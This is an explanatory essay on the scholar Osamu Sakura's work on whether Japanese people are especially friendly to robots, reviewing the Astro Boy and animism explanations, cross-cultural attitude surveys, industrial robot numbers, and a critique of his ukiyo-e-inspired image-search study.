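# Osamu Sakura on Japanese attitudes to robots: Astro Boy, animism and the evidence

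## The claim that Japan is friendly to robots, and its usual explanations

Osamu Sakura is a Japanese scholar of science, technology and society, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape one another. Much of his recent work deals with the friendliness claim, the common belief that Japanese people like and accept robots more than Westerners do. People who make this claim usually explain it in one of two ways. Some credit Astro Boy, the benevolent boy robot of Osamu Tezuka's comics and cartoons. Others credit animism, the belief or feeling that animals, plants, places or objects have a spirit or life, and with it Shinto, Japan's indigenous religious tradition, in which spirits called kami may dwell in natural things and objects. Sakura doubts the claim in its popular form, though he has not dismissed animism.

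Sakura studied primates before he turned to robots. In 1987 he held a junior post at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, and he later joined field projects on chimpanzees in West Africa, according to the national database of research grants, KAKEN, in *佐倉 統 Sakura Osamu*. He took his doctorate at Kyoto, taught at Yokohama National University and then worked for about 25 years at the University of Tokyo, where he became professor of information studies in 2007 and was dean from 2015 to 2018. From 2017 he also led a research group at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a national AI institute, according to the University of Tokyo's *教授 / Professor 佐倉 統 SAKURA, Osamu*. KAKEN lists him as a professor at Jissen Women's University for fiscal 2026. He was speaking on public dislike of new technology as early as 2007, and in 2019 he gave a talk on whether AI is a friend,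 a servant or an enemy. From 2019 to 2022 he ran a project on whether "techno-animism", the habit of reading life or spirit into machines, helps to explain how societies accept AI and robots. His fullest treatment in English is Sakura (2021), *Robot and ukiyo-e*, which compares pictures of people with robots. He followed it with a one-page lecture abstract, Sakura (2022), *AIと安心感* ("AI and the sense of security"), and a 2024 essay on thinking about robots within "culture", which appears in RIKEN AIP's *ジャーナル論文 / Journal*.

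The popular view holds that Japanese people are warmer to robots than other people are, that Astro Boy, or animism and Shinto, made them so, and that this warmth is an advantage for Japan or for anyone who will have to live among intelligent machines. These are separate claims, and any of them could be false even if the others were true. People might be fond of robots for reasons unrelated to religion, and a fondness with ancient religious roots might still be a poor basis for policy. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), a critic of the popular view, divided it in nearly the same way in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"). He asked whether Japanese attitudes to robots really are animistic or friendly, whether they come from tradition, and whether such attitudes suit a society that people and machines share.

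All of this appears in one short essay, the MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, by Joi Ito, then the lab's director. Ito recalls a childhood full of animated cyborgs and notes that the city of Niiza, north of Tokyo, registered Astro Boy as a resident. He then describes a meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor attributed the country's success with robots to Shinto. The professor showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was treated as a colleague. Ito ends by recommending such beliefs to everybody, to counter the idea that humans are a privileged class who may exploit the rest of the world. He also wrongly calls Shinto Japan's official religion, although the 1947 constitution separates religion from the state. *Robot animism* (2019), a post on the Shinto blog Green Shinto, welcomes his argument and calls for the rethinking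 to go further, towards an outlook that puts the Earth at the centre.

Writers often cite the number of robots in Japan as evidence that the country is friendly to them. Kuniko Miyanaga, in *Popularity of Robots in Japan*, put Japan's share at about 70 percent of the world total and asked why the machines had caused none of the "culture shock" that she saw in Europe and the Middle East. That figure is out of date. Japan had the largest stock of industrial robots until 2015, when China passed it, and Sakura lists Singapore and South Korea as the two countries ahead of Japan in robots per worker. The number of robots is also weak evidence of how people feel about them, because factories buy robots for the work they do. Miyanaga herself reports that most analysts had looked to working conditions for an explanation. Surveys of attitudes are more direct evidence, and most of those that Sakura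 reviews found no significant difference between cultures in dislike of robots or attachment to them.

Joi Ito values the Japanese attitude to robots on moral grounds, while Ueda and Kimura see an economic advantage in it. Their *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* ("A society where 'artificial intelligence' and 'humans' coexist") begins from a lasting Japanese admiration for humanlike robots, links it to the country's early lead in humanoid research, and identifies a market abroad in other ageing societies with too few workers. Kureha (2022), in a later talk also called *日本人とロボット*, summarised the most assertive version of the view, which he opposes, as the claim that techno-animism is an attitude peculiar to the Japanese and a superior one. Sakura does not simply oppose such favourable views. He too suggests that some traits of Japanese culture can help people live alongside robots and AI.

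### Astro Boy

Astro Boy's Japanese name is Tetsuwan Atomu, roughly "Iron-Arm Atom". According to *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy* (Natsume, 2022), he first appeared in *Ambassador Atom*, a serial of 1951 and 1952 in the boys' monthly *Shōnen*, and had his own series there from April 1952 until the magazine folded in March 1968. A television cartoon began in 1963. In the story, a scientist builds the robot to replace his dead son, then rejects him because he cannot grow, and sells him to a circus. A kinder professor takes him in, and the robot, powered by a 100,000-horsepower atomic motor, defends both humans and robots.

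The historian of science Kenji Ito (2010), in *Vor Astro Boy* ("Before Astro Boy"), describes Astro Boy as an independent machine with human traits, high intelligence and the ability to make his own moral judgments. Ito thinks this is among the most widespread images of a robot in Japan today, and perhaps the dominant one. If Astro Boy was the first robot that several generations of children met, it would hardly be surprising that they grew up expecting robots to be kind.

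The best support for the explanation comes from engineers. In *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs* ("The Astro Boy discourse"), Cosima Wagner quotes Yōji Umetani, an emeritus professor of engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who wrote in 2005 that an "Astro Boy dream" inspires and steers Japanese robotics. He said that the leading researchers had dreamed of the character since middle school, chose robotics for that reason, and are convinced that there would be no robotics without the stories. Wagner treats him as one voice among many. The pattern has continued beyond Tezuka's first readers. In a 2026 Keio University interview, *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan's World-Leading HAI Technology*, the AI researcher Masahiko Osawa says he aims to build Doraemon, the robot cat from another much-loved manga.

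This testimony explains why some people build robots, and perhaps why they build them in human form, but it doesn't show that the public welcomes the results. The people giving it also have something to gain. For *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Selma Šabanović interviewed and observed Japanese roboticists, and found that they invoked culture both to ground their research and to make society more likely to accept it. An engineer who traces a humanoid robot back to Astro Boy may be sincere while also making a case for the robot.

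Kenji Ito asks how a robot like Astro Boy became imaginable, since Japanese fiction before the war had almost nothing like him. He describes four earlier types. Three come from Jūza Unno, whom he calls the founding father of Japanese science fiction. Annette, in a story of 1937, is an artificial woman made of synthetic tissue, much like the creatures in *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". She is passive, but she and her kind seem independent enough to replace humanity one day. Mister F., in a novel of 1939, is a double of a Japanese boy, built by a Russian scientist who sends him on secret operations in Japan. He obeys the enemy completely, but runs amok when he breaks. Princess Olga, of 1940 and 1941, has vacuum tubes and an "electric brain" and is a superb assistant, but she lacks the personality to form a friendship. The fourth is Tankurō, the comic hero of a manga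 by Gajō Sakamoto that began in 1934. He is a black iron ball with a samurai's topknot who pulls swords and cannon out of holes in his body, and it is unclear whether he is a robot or a man inside a tank.

Ito concludes that Japanese robots of the period did not differ much from European ones. They were either machines with little or no mind or artificial organisms with something like a human mind, and they had human qualities only in nonsense comedy and children's tales. Sun, a graduate student at Nagoya University, similarly calls Tezuka's gentle robots an anomaly in *マンガにおけるロボットのステレオタイプ* ("Stereotypes of robots in manga"), compared with both Western robots and those in Japanese works from before and during the war.

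Ito argues that the standing of science had changed. Defeat, and above all the atomic bomb, left many Japanese people with enormous expectations of modern technology, which Ito himself notes is ironic. Atomic energy stood for a science that could do anything, and fact and fantasy became harder to tell apart. Computers were still almost unknown, so people weren't basing their ideas of robots on real thinking machines, and a robot with a conscience and an atomic motor seemed plausible. Ito's earlier conference abstract, *Before Astroboy*, described the character as an expression of "extreme optimism" about science and of Japan's future as a technological utopia. Tezuka's own view was darker. Keiko Kamijo's *【本と名言365】手塚治虫*, an entry on Tezuka in a series on books and sayings, describes Astro Boy as a story about the unhappiness that science brings as well as the happiness, and quotes Tezuka's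 warning that no amount of science will make people into gods.

Maika Nakao, another historian of this material, has written on the role of atomic energy in the Princess Olga novel, and her chapter "Robots in Japanese popular culture" appears in Funk and Irrgang's edited volume *Robotics in Germany and Japan*. In *Robot and ukiyo-e*, Sakura groups her with Ito as a scholar who looks for the root of robot acceptance in science fiction and manga. He calls work of this kind "important and interesting" but objects that few researchers have connected the acceptance of robots with actual relationships between people, then turns to his own study of pictures. This is the closest he comes to discussing Astro Boy there, and he does not mention the character in the 2022 abstract. Some readers know him as a critic of the Astro Boy explanation, but he neither endorses nor refutes it in these two texts.

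### Animism and Shinto

Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, attributed Japan's acceptance of robots to a general Japanese outlook older than his comics. In the MIT Media Lab essay, Joi Ito quotes him as saying that the Japanese draw no line between man and his surroundings, and that "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us", including insects and rocks. In Japan, Tezuka adds, one finds "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance". Ito gives no source or date for the remark and introduces it as a comment on Buddhism, although the quoted words mention neither a religion nor Astro Boy.

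The appeal to animism covers two separate arguments. One is that Japan lacks the Christian doctrine that sets humans above the rest of nature, so there is no such doctrine for a humanlike machine to offend. Sakura similarly suggests that Japanese primatologists were readier to treat monkeys and apes as humanlike because Christianity had influenced them less, and he cites a 1960 work by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao in support. He also cites Edward Morse, the American zoologist who lectured on Darwin's theory in Japan in the nineteenth century and was surprised to meet almost no hostility after the friction he had known at home. Sakura knows this tradition well. KAKEN lists his 2011 articles on Umesao and a 2009 chapter on science, technology and views of life, in a book on human ideas of animals that Takuji Okuno co-edited.

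The positive argument goes further and attributes spirits, or something like them, to machines. Sakura credits the name "techno-animism" to the American anthropologist Anne Allison, whose book *Millennial Monsters* (2006) is about Japanese toys and popular culture. The anthropologist Fabio Gygi sets out her reasoning in *Robot Companions* before criticising it. Max Weber had held that capitalism drains the world of enchantment, and Allison replied that consumer goods restore some of it in Japan. In her view, people give cute characters and cuddly toys a kind of life by growing attached to them, and popular culture routinely mixes robots, spirits and animals without regard for the line between human and non-human. She traced this to an "animist unconscious" fed partly by folklore and religion but also, in large part, by commerce.

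Jennifer Robertson, also an anthropologist, made the religious argument far more directly in 2010. In the passage that Gygi quotes, she names Shinto as the foremost reason why Japanese people see robots as benign. She describes kami as vital energies present in trees, streams and insects, and also in things that people make, such as dolls, cars and robots. She adds that the word *inochi*, "life", can mean the essential quality of either a living being or a made object like a puppet. Together, these premises make a robot a living thing and part of the natural world. This is the strongest version of the explanation, because it covers machines explicitly and does not rely on a comic book. But it depends on the belief being ancient and continuous, which Gygi and others dispute.

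Another explanation draws on Buddhism. In 2019 the temple Kōdai-ji in Kyoto introduced Mindar, an android in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, which delivers sermons on the Heart Sutra. The historian Odori, in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, religion, gender"), connects the acceptance of a Buddha nature in such a machine with the Buddhist teaching that grasses, trees and land all attain Buddhahood. Robertson links the supposed warmth towards robots to Shinto, Odori links it to Buddhism, and Allison links it to a mixture of folklore and commerce. These explanations could all be partly right, but an explanation that can draw on any available religion is hard to prove wrong.

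Kenji Ito's chronology is a more specific problem for the religious explanation. Shinto and Buddhism were no weaker in 1939 than in 1951, yet the robot of 1939 was Mister F. A defender might point to Gakutensoku, which Odori describes as Japan's first robot. The botanist Makoto Nishimura built it in 1926 to meditate and write instead of labouring, and gave it a face like that of a Buddha or a high priest. Or the defender might say that religion made people receptive to what Tezuka later created. In *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People*, the roboticist Atsuo Takanishi (2011) allows for the influence of both manga and animation and a distinctive religious outlook. This combined account is probably the most believable form of the popular explanation, but it means accepting that animism by itself did not produce a friendly robot before the particular circumstances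 of the postwar years.

Much also depends on what "techno-animism" means. Kureha defines the attitude he criticises as recognising a soul in artefacts and seeking friendly relations with them, against a religious background of animism. Sakura's *AIと安心感* defines techno-animism more broadly, as a feeling or attitude of seeing elements of life in machines and other artefacts. This definition doesn't require religion or belief in a soul, and it isn't limited to Japanese people. It would include someone in Belgium who talks to a vacuum cleaner as if it were alive.

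## Do surveys show that Japanese people like robots more?

Near the start of *Robot and ukiyo-e*, Sakura writes that it "has not been confirmed" that robots are popular in Japan because people there feel attached to them. He adds that a few studies found slightly more dislike of robots in Japan than in Western countries. Yet he soon takes "the ready acceptance of robots in Japan" for granted and sets out to explain it. Whether he can hold both views depends on what it means for a country to be friendly to robots. It could mean that the country uses many industrial robots, or that its people like robots, are willing to live with them, or think objects can have souls. Popular accounts switch between these meanings, but the evidence for each is different.

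### Liking

Researchers usually gauge how much people like robots by measuring negative attitudes towards them. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, developed by the Japanese psychologist Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues, has 14 statements such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". People rate their agreement from one to five, which gives separate scores for unease about interacting with robots, about their influence on society and about emotion in dealings with them. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave the scale to 467 people from seven countries. They recruited about half of them at universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

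Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots and Mexicans were the most negative, though only 21 Mexicans took part. The Japanese average for interaction was 1.75, which was clearly less negative than the Chinese (2.17) and German (2.10) averages and not reliably different from the British (1.67) or American (1.49) ones. On emotion, the Japanese were the most uneasy of the seven groups, at 2.84, but only their difference from the Germans (2.49) was statistically significant, and only just. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that, contrary to popular belief, the Japanese did not love robots. They suggested that people who see real robots more often may know more about their shortcomings.

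The sample makes even these modest differences hard to interpret. Members of the Aibo communities were more positive about robots than other people, and they made up 60 percent of the Japanese sample but only 38 percent of the German one. The Japanese advantage over the Germans on interaction may therefore partly reflect how people were recruited. A table that splits each country by community doesn't resolve this, because it gives both Japanese groups a higher interaction score than the Japanese sample as a whole, which is impossible.

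Sakura cites this survey as one of the few that found more dislike in Japan. Its results on emotion support him when the Japanese are compared with the Germans, but little else in it does. He also cites *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, which found that the British had more negative feelings about humanoid robots than the Japanese. Nationality accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores for negative feelings. The researchers questioned 100 people in each country in early 2014, half of them in their twenties and half in their fifties, with equal numbers of men and women. All had been born in the country and had lived nowhere else. Only one result gives Sakura some support. British people in their twenties expected more good from humanoids than Japanese people of the same age did, though the difference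 was only marginally significant.

Three statements in the same survey measured a deeper objection to humanoid robots, for instance that developing them is blasphemous. If Christian doctrine made Westerners uneasy about artificial people, one would expect the British to agree with these statements more than the Japanese, but Nomura and colleagues found no difference between the countries. Religious commitment also did not predict people's feelings about humanoids, although the researchers measured it only crudely, with a single question about having nothing to do with religion.

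Sakura also cites *Cultural Differences in Perception and Attitude towards Robots* (Haring, Mougenot and colleagues, 2014), which compared Japan with Europe. According to Kureha's critique, the Japanese and European students in that study were equally positive about robots. Nomura led an earlier survey, published in 2008, of students in Japan, South Korea and the United States. Kureha reports that the Koreans and Americans had both favourable and unfavourable images of robots, while the Japanese held neither kind very strongly.

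So Sakura is right that nobody has confirmed a special Japanese affection for robots, but his citations give much less support to the suggestion that Japanese people dislike them more. There is some better evidence elsewhere. In *Who like androids more*, Bartneck (2008) showed people conventional robots and highly humanlike androids, and Americans liked them more on average than Japanese people did. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) review the field in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* and mention a study in which Japanese participants accepted and trusted robots less than Germans did. They call the literature fragmented, which seems fair.

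One problem may be that people asked about robots tell researchers what their country is supposed to think. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, tried to get round this by combining questionnaires with an implicit association test, in which people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. People tend to be quicker when things they associate share a key, so sorting faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words is counted as an unpleasant association. The participants were 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University.

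In the questionnaires, the Japanese were warmer towards robots. Both groups preferred people to robots, but the preference was about half a point weaker among Japanese men than American men on a seven-point scale. Japanese men also rated their feelings towards robots about half a point warmer on an eleven-point scale. In the test of pleasant associations, both nationalities associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and to the same degree. In a second test, both groups associated robots with weapons, but the Americans did so more strongly. The Japanese faculty members who took part had far more experience of robots than the Americans, such as seeing them at events or touching them. MacDorman and colleagues judged the differences far too small to show a "robot mania" and looked to history, economic structure and government policy to explain why Japan had adopted so many robots.

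Diana and colleagues later found the same pattern with Dutch and Japanese participants. The Japanese were more positive on the questionnaire, but the implicit test showed a moderate preference for humans in both countries, with no difference between them. More than half of the 389 Japanese recruits did not complete the study, compared with roughly three in ten of the Dutch recruits who were not locked out by a technical fault. People who finish a study about robots may not be typical.

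The two experiments may mean that Japanese people feel some pressure to say they like robots. MacDorman and colleagues raised this possibility, and Kureha also discusses it, warning that university staff are a poor sample of a nation. But MacDorman and colleagues also point out that the implicit test can pick up associations that people have absorbed from the surrounding culture and do not endorse, so its results can't be taken as what people really believe. The safest conclusion is that Japanese people sometimes describe themselves as a little warmer to robots, depending on how researchers ask.

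### Living with robots

The few relevant surveys suggest that being fond of robots and accepting them in daily life don't always go together. In a review of earlier work in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) describe a survey of Americans, Germans and Japanese that is about the closest evidence in the literature for acceptance without special affection. The Americans had the most experience with robots, were the most interested in buying one for the home and had the most favourable view of robots that look human. The Japanese, however, were the most comfortable with robots as part of daily life.

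In their own experiments, Castelo and Sarvary showed people pictures of home robots, asked how creepy or unnerving it would be to interact with them, and converted the answers into a comfort score from 0 to 10. The first experiment included 250 Americans and 143 Japanese. The Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with two simple, machine-like robots, Jibo and Kuri, but their score fell sharply, from about 7.2 to 4.9, for Nadine, an android with skin and hair. The Japanese score fell only from about 6.2 to 5.5, a drop too small to count as reliable. However, the Japanese participants took the survey in English, which must have excluded many Japanese people.

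A second experiment tested the Japanese participants in Japanese, and this time they and the Americans were equally comfortable with Kuri. The Japanese rated their comfort with Nadine at 5.2, and the Americans rated theirs at 3.3. The Japanese were also more comfortable with a "perfect" robot, which was actually a photograph of the woman Nadine was modelled on. Castelo and Sarvary conclude that human likeness lowers comfort among Americans but not among Japanese people. That is too strong, because the Japanese in the second experiment were also clearly less comfortable with Nadine than with Kuri, though the difference was about half as large as among the Americans.

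If Japanese attitudes to robots do differ, the difference is most likely to appear with humanlike robots. The British and Japanese answers on humanoids fit this, as does Haring and colleagues' finding, which Sakura also uses, that Japanese participants were more likely than Europeans to want a robot to look human. But Kureha notes a 2017 online comparison in which Americans felt more comfortable with humanoids than Japanese people did.

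Kanya (2024) made the most recent of these comparisons in *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, a diploma thesis from Vienna. Japanese participants felt more uneasy than Austrians about the small robot in the study, and Kanya concluded that the work did not support Japan's reputation as the friendlier country. Bartneck and colleagues warned in 2007 that if attitudes depend on exposure to robots, their own figures would be a snapshot, and they proposed repeating the survey once robots were much more common. The warning applies to nearly all of this research. Most participants answered before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they were thinking of robot dogs and humanoids, so it would be a mistake to read their answers as present-day Japanese opinion of AI.

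### Souls in objects

Kureha reports two surveys that do find a difference in belief in souls. Kiyo Yamagata (1999) asked young people in Japan, Britain and Ireland whether living and non-living things alike have life or a spirit, and more of the Japanese said yes. Yuko Takahashi (2020), in a study of religious culture and the number of autopsies on pets, asked Japanese and American students whether a soul can dwell in things, and the Japanese agreed significantly more often. Kureha is critical of techno-animism but accepts that these results give it some support.

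This support is limited because neither question mentioned robots, and someone who believes that a soul can dwell in a thing may not believe that a particular machine has one. Yamagata's survey also asked whether humans, animals and plants are all fellows. More than 70 percent said yes whatever their nationality or religion, according to Kureha's 2022 talk. A sense of kinship with the rest of nature was therefore common to all three countries, but they differed in their beliefs about lifeless things.

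In Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment, with about 200 people from each country, the Japanese were more inclined to credit robots with a mind, a soul and consciousness. In their second experiment, the Japanese had also rated robots as more lifelike, at 2.56 against 2.23 on a five-point scale, and people who found robots more lifelike tended to be more comfortable with them. This is the best survey evidence that something like animism affects how people respond to robots, but it is a correlation, and both nationalities' average ratings were nearer the lifeless end of the scale. By contrast, in a small pilot study by Ikari and colleagues (2021), *Morphology and Emotional Rating of Robots*, 23 Japanese students and 15 English speakers rated pictures of 19 robots, and the Japanese tended to see them as more machine-like. The sample was too small for this result to be more than suggestive,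 but Ikari and colleagues wondered whether people who grow up with characters like Doraemon find real robots mechanical by comparison.

People could believe that a robot has a soul without being friendly towards it. Kureha gives the example of someone who gets angry at a bad television picture and hits the set, treating it as if it were alive but still being violent towards it. He also cites research on children who mistreated a robot out of curiosity, for fun or because others told them to, even though they saw it as humanlike and not as a mere machine. So even if the surveys of Yamagata and Takahashi are entirely right about souls, they do not show whether Japanese people like robots or are kind to them.

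When MacDorman and colleagues interviewed Japanese robotics researchers, many cited Shinto animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none said they believed in it themselves.

### Robot numbers and "ready acceptance"

Japan's large number of industrial robots is the least disputed part of its record with robots, and the part least related to people's feelings about them. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States, yet in surveys over the following decade Americans liked robots about as much as the Japanese did, and sometimes more. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japan kept its factories while other rich economies moved into services, and that its car and electronics exporters gained from automation. Companies that brought in robots also tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. Kureha similarly argues that workers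 who expect lifetime employment have little reason to resist a robot, whether or not they think it has a soul. He adds that resistance might appear if that security goes.

Sakura's own figures also make explanations specific to Japan less convincing, since China has more industrial robots than Japan, and Singapore and South Korea have more per worker. Shinto, for example, cannot explain Singapore's use of robots. Lee and Šabanović (2014) note that researchers also credit animism and favourable media images for South Korea's good opinion of robots, but add that South Korea made service robots part of its national information technology policy, which is a more direct reason for their spread.

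Sakura responds by considering East Asia as a whole, where he suspects that a shared cultural background favours robots. This explanation fits the figures better than an appeal to Shinto does, but it still infers people's attitudes from the number of robots in use. In the seven-country survey, the Chinese were more negative about interacting with robots than the British or the Americans, yet China went on to install more robots than any other country. East Asians also may not share one outlook on nature. Kureha cites a 2015 study in which Chinese respondents tended to see nature as a resource and Koreans saw it as a partner to live with, while the Japanese, like the Americans, thought of it as scenery. Sakura asks for systematic comparisons within East Asia, to get beyond the usual contrast between Japan and the West.

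People can accept robots at work, and perhaps at home, without being attached to them. Sakura can therefore doubt that Japanese people feel affection for robots and still ask why they accepted them easily, without contradicting himself. But this does not show that acceptance is as general as he assumes. The factory figures are good evidence that Japanese employers wanted robots and that workers did not stop them, while the evidence on robots in daily life is thin and mixed. Sakura's explanation is that Japanese people treat robots rather like fellow members of society. That claim is about social feeling, so it needs evidence other than the number of robots in factories.

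## Sakura's own explanation: people and robots looking at the same thing

Sakura looks for that evidence in pictures. In *Robot and ukiyo-e*, he assumes that people who photograph or draw a human with a robot reveal, often without meaning to, how they see the relationship between the two. The French historian Philippe Ariès had similarly used paintings to study past ideas of childhood. Sakura reasons that if Japanese pictures tend to arrange the human and robot differently from Western ones, the two societies may think of robots differently. He calls the analysis preliminary.

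### The picture count

Sakura ran Google image searches in English and Japanese in February and June 2021, with two sets of keywords. Set 1 was "robot, human, relationships" and set 2 was "robots, people, interpersonal", each with a Japanese equivalent. From each search he took the first 100 pictures that showed a person or a robot. He sorted those that showed both by whether the two faced each other or looked in the same direction, which included both looking out at the viewer. He kept separate counts of pictures with several figures looking different ways and pictures in which he could not tell where they were looking.

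| Search | Facing each other | Looking the same way | Share facing each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, English | 39 | 12 | 76% |
| Set 1, Japanese | 12 | 21 | 36% |
| Set 2, English | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Set 2, Japanese | 11 | 16 | 41% |

The two sets of keywords gave much the same contrast, which supports Sakura, but his statistics overstate it. A chi-square test measures how far counts like these depart from what we would expect if language made no difference. In set 1, 51 of the 84 pictures in the table show the pair facing each other, and 51 of the 84 come from the English search. If language made no difference, about 31 of the English pictures (51 × 51 ÷ 84) should show the pair face to face. In fact 39 do, about eight more than expected, and the other three counts are also off by about eight. Squaring each difference, dividing it by the expected count and adding the four results gives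 about 13.5, but Sakura prints 16.7. For set 2 the same calculation gives 8.1, and he prints 16.8.

Both differences remain statistically significant. If language made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about twice in 10,000 tries for set 1 and about four times in 1,000 for set 2. Sakura reports a probability below 0.005 for set 2, which fits the lower figure of 8.1 rather than the printed 16.8, so the error may be only in the chi-square.

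The largest difference in set 1 was in pictures of robots without people, which made up half of the Japanese pictures, compared with 15 of the English ones. Sakura takes this as a sign that people in Japan regard robots as somewhat independent beings, which one can discuss without mentioning humans. But the difference does not seem to have recurred in set 2. The chi-square across all categories was 42.4 for set 1, and these pictures contributed nearly 19 of that. For set 2 the total was only 9.15, just short of significance, and the two gaze categories account for about 8.4 of it, which leaves almost nothing for robots without people. The wording of the search may be the reason. The Japanese word for "relationships" in set 1, *kankei*, can also mean "connected with", so the search may have found any pictures to do with robots. The phrase in set 2 refers only to relations between people.

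The most obvious objection to the study is that its results may reflect how Google's search engine works rather than anything about Japan. Sakura replies that he sees no reason why the search engine should link the composition of a picture to the language of a search. He adds that any bias most likely comes from training data that reflect real society. His own experience makes the first reply hard to accept. When he wanted to try the same method on pictures of people with monkeys, he found that the word "relation" brought up diagrams of evolutionary descent. Keywords can clearly affect what kind of picture appears, and their effect may differ between languages.

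The second reply is better, but the society behind the pictures includes stock-photo agencies, news sites and company press offices. If many English-language sites buy the same few photographs of a robot shaking hands, or close imitations of them, one agency's taste could be mistaken for a culture's attitude. The chi-square test assumes that the pictures are independent, and Sakura does not report where they came from. His printed example of a shared gaze is a photograph for which he thanks Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known builder of androids, and roboticists have their own reasons for choosing how to appear with their machines. English is also used in many places outside "Europe and the United States", the region to which he attributes the face-to-face pictures.

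Sorting the pictures required judgement too. Sakura writes that there was "no ambiguity in classification", yet he could not determine the gaze in 24 English and eight Japanese pictures in set 1. If all 24 of the English ones had shown a shared gaze, that search would have come out almost even, at 39 to 36. That is an extreme case, but it shows how much the result depends on the pictures he left out. He mentions no second person who sorted the pictures independently. He also knew what he hoped to find. *Theoretical and comparative studies of the concept of "techno-animism"* (Sakura, 2023), the final report on his research grant, lists a 2019 talk called "Robots, Ukiyo-e and Apes" and another that applied the idea of viewing together to relations between people and AI. A repeat of the count by people who didn't know the hypothesis would resolve many of these doubts.

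### Viewing together

Babies in their first few months cannot follow their mother's gaze to an object. At about nine months they begin to attend to the same thing as she does. Psychologists call this joint attention and regard it as a milestone in development. Sakura emphasises that looking where a partner looks requires mental capacities similar to the partner's. A picture of a robot and a person looking at the same thing therefore presents the robot as able to pay attention as a person can.

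Sakura takes the rest of the theory from the psychiatrist and psychoanalyst Osamu Kitayama, who studied mothers and children in ukiyo-e, the popular woodblock prints of the Edo period (1600–1867). Kitayama noticed that mother and child were often looking at the same object, such as a toy windmill, and called this "viewing together". The object, or third item, is often something that will soon be gone, like a soap bubble, a firefly or falling blossom. Sakura thinks this may help explain why relationships in Japan are sensitive and subtle at their best, but at their worst require people to constantly guess what others feel.

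According to Sakura, Kitayama found viewing together in about 20 percent of 213 mother-and-child prints, or about half under a broader definition, compared with roughly 5 percent of comparable Western paintings. Kitayama (2021) gives a larger count in *Psychoanalytical Observations of Japanese Ukiyo-e Mother-Child-Relations Past and Present*. He looked through nearly 15,000 prints, found about 370 of a mother and child, and classified 350. More than 30 percent showed viewing together. The proportion rose to about half when he included prints of a mother helping a child play with something, or of the two busy side by side, as when a mother makes dumplings while her child plays with the rice powder.

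The Western figure matters more than the discrepancy between 20 and 30 percent. It seems to come mainly from Italian paintings of the Madonna and child, and Kitayama says that no precise comparison is possible because Western art has no genre like ukiyo-e. Madonnas were objects of devotion, whereas most of these prints were commercial pictures of beautiful women. Kitayama also found many Christian reliefs and sculptures in which mother and child seem to share a world. He suggests that carving two figures from one piece of material draws them together. If so, the same religious subject can produce different poses in different media, which complicates Sakura's count because he combined photographs and illustrations.

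Neither kind of picture records how mothers behaved. Kitayama points out that the artists, sellers and buyers of the prints were all men, that nearly all the children shown are boys, and that fathers do not appear. In a footnote, Sakura cites Yūko Tanaka, a scholar of Edo culture, who thinks the mother and child stand in for a man and a woman as part of the prints' erotic appeal.

Another reason for caution is that many of the prints may follow one successful artist, in which case they are not separate observations of Japanese family life. In *浮世絵にみる母と子の図像* ("Images of mother and child in ukiyo-e"), the art historian Asaka Suwaki (2016) collected more than 900 prints of children, about 300 of them showing a mother and child, and concluded that Kitagawa Utamaro had in effect established the subject. Production rose after him, and artists who had never been his pupils borrowed his themes and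 designs. Suwaki argues that he was already making such prints before the government tightened its control of publishing in the 1790s, and that he used the restrictions as an opportunity to broaden pictures of beautiful women. Scholars had tended to see the prints as a fallback forced on him by the restrictions. She does think the everyday life of mothers and children was an unusual subject compared with the art of other cultures at the time, which supports Kitayama.

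Sakura makes a stronger claim than Kitayama does. He says Kitayama identified a pattern of communication "unique to Japanese interpersonal relationships". In the lecture, Kitayama speaks of a relative difference between East and West and shows a German exception, Caspar David Friedrich, whose figures stand shoulder to shoulder before a view. Joint attention develops in children everywhere. Watching people would be a better way than counting prints to find out whether Japanese adults rely on it more, and researchers have begun to do this. The University of Wisconsin-Green Bay's *Do You See What I See?* describes a comparison of caregivers with preschool children in the United States and Japan, which found differences in what mothers focused on. Such studies cannot show how people regard robots, but they could test the first half of Sakura's argument.

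The pose may also be popular because it is attractive. Miura (2004), in *Interpretation and Impression of Ambiguous Eye Gaze of a Mother and Child*, changed where the figures were looking in a traditional Japanese picture and added an object for them to look at. Compositions with joint attention made a good impression on observers, even when the figures looked away in parallel rather than at each other. Someone who wants a robot to look appealing could therefore choose the pose for its effect, whatever they believe about robots.

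### Robots as fellows

Sakura links viewing together to social standing through *seken*, a term that Kinya Abe, a Japanese historian of Europe, used to explain how Japanese society works. The word combines "world" and "in between", and roughly means the other people whose opinion one has to consider. Abe thought that individuals make up Western society, whereas in Japan the seken defines the individual. The seken is vague and hard to put into words, but it strictly limits what people do and think. Sakura does not know whether viewing together produces the seken, the reverse, or each reinforces the other, but he concludes that Japanese pictures unconsciously present robots as members of the same seken as people.

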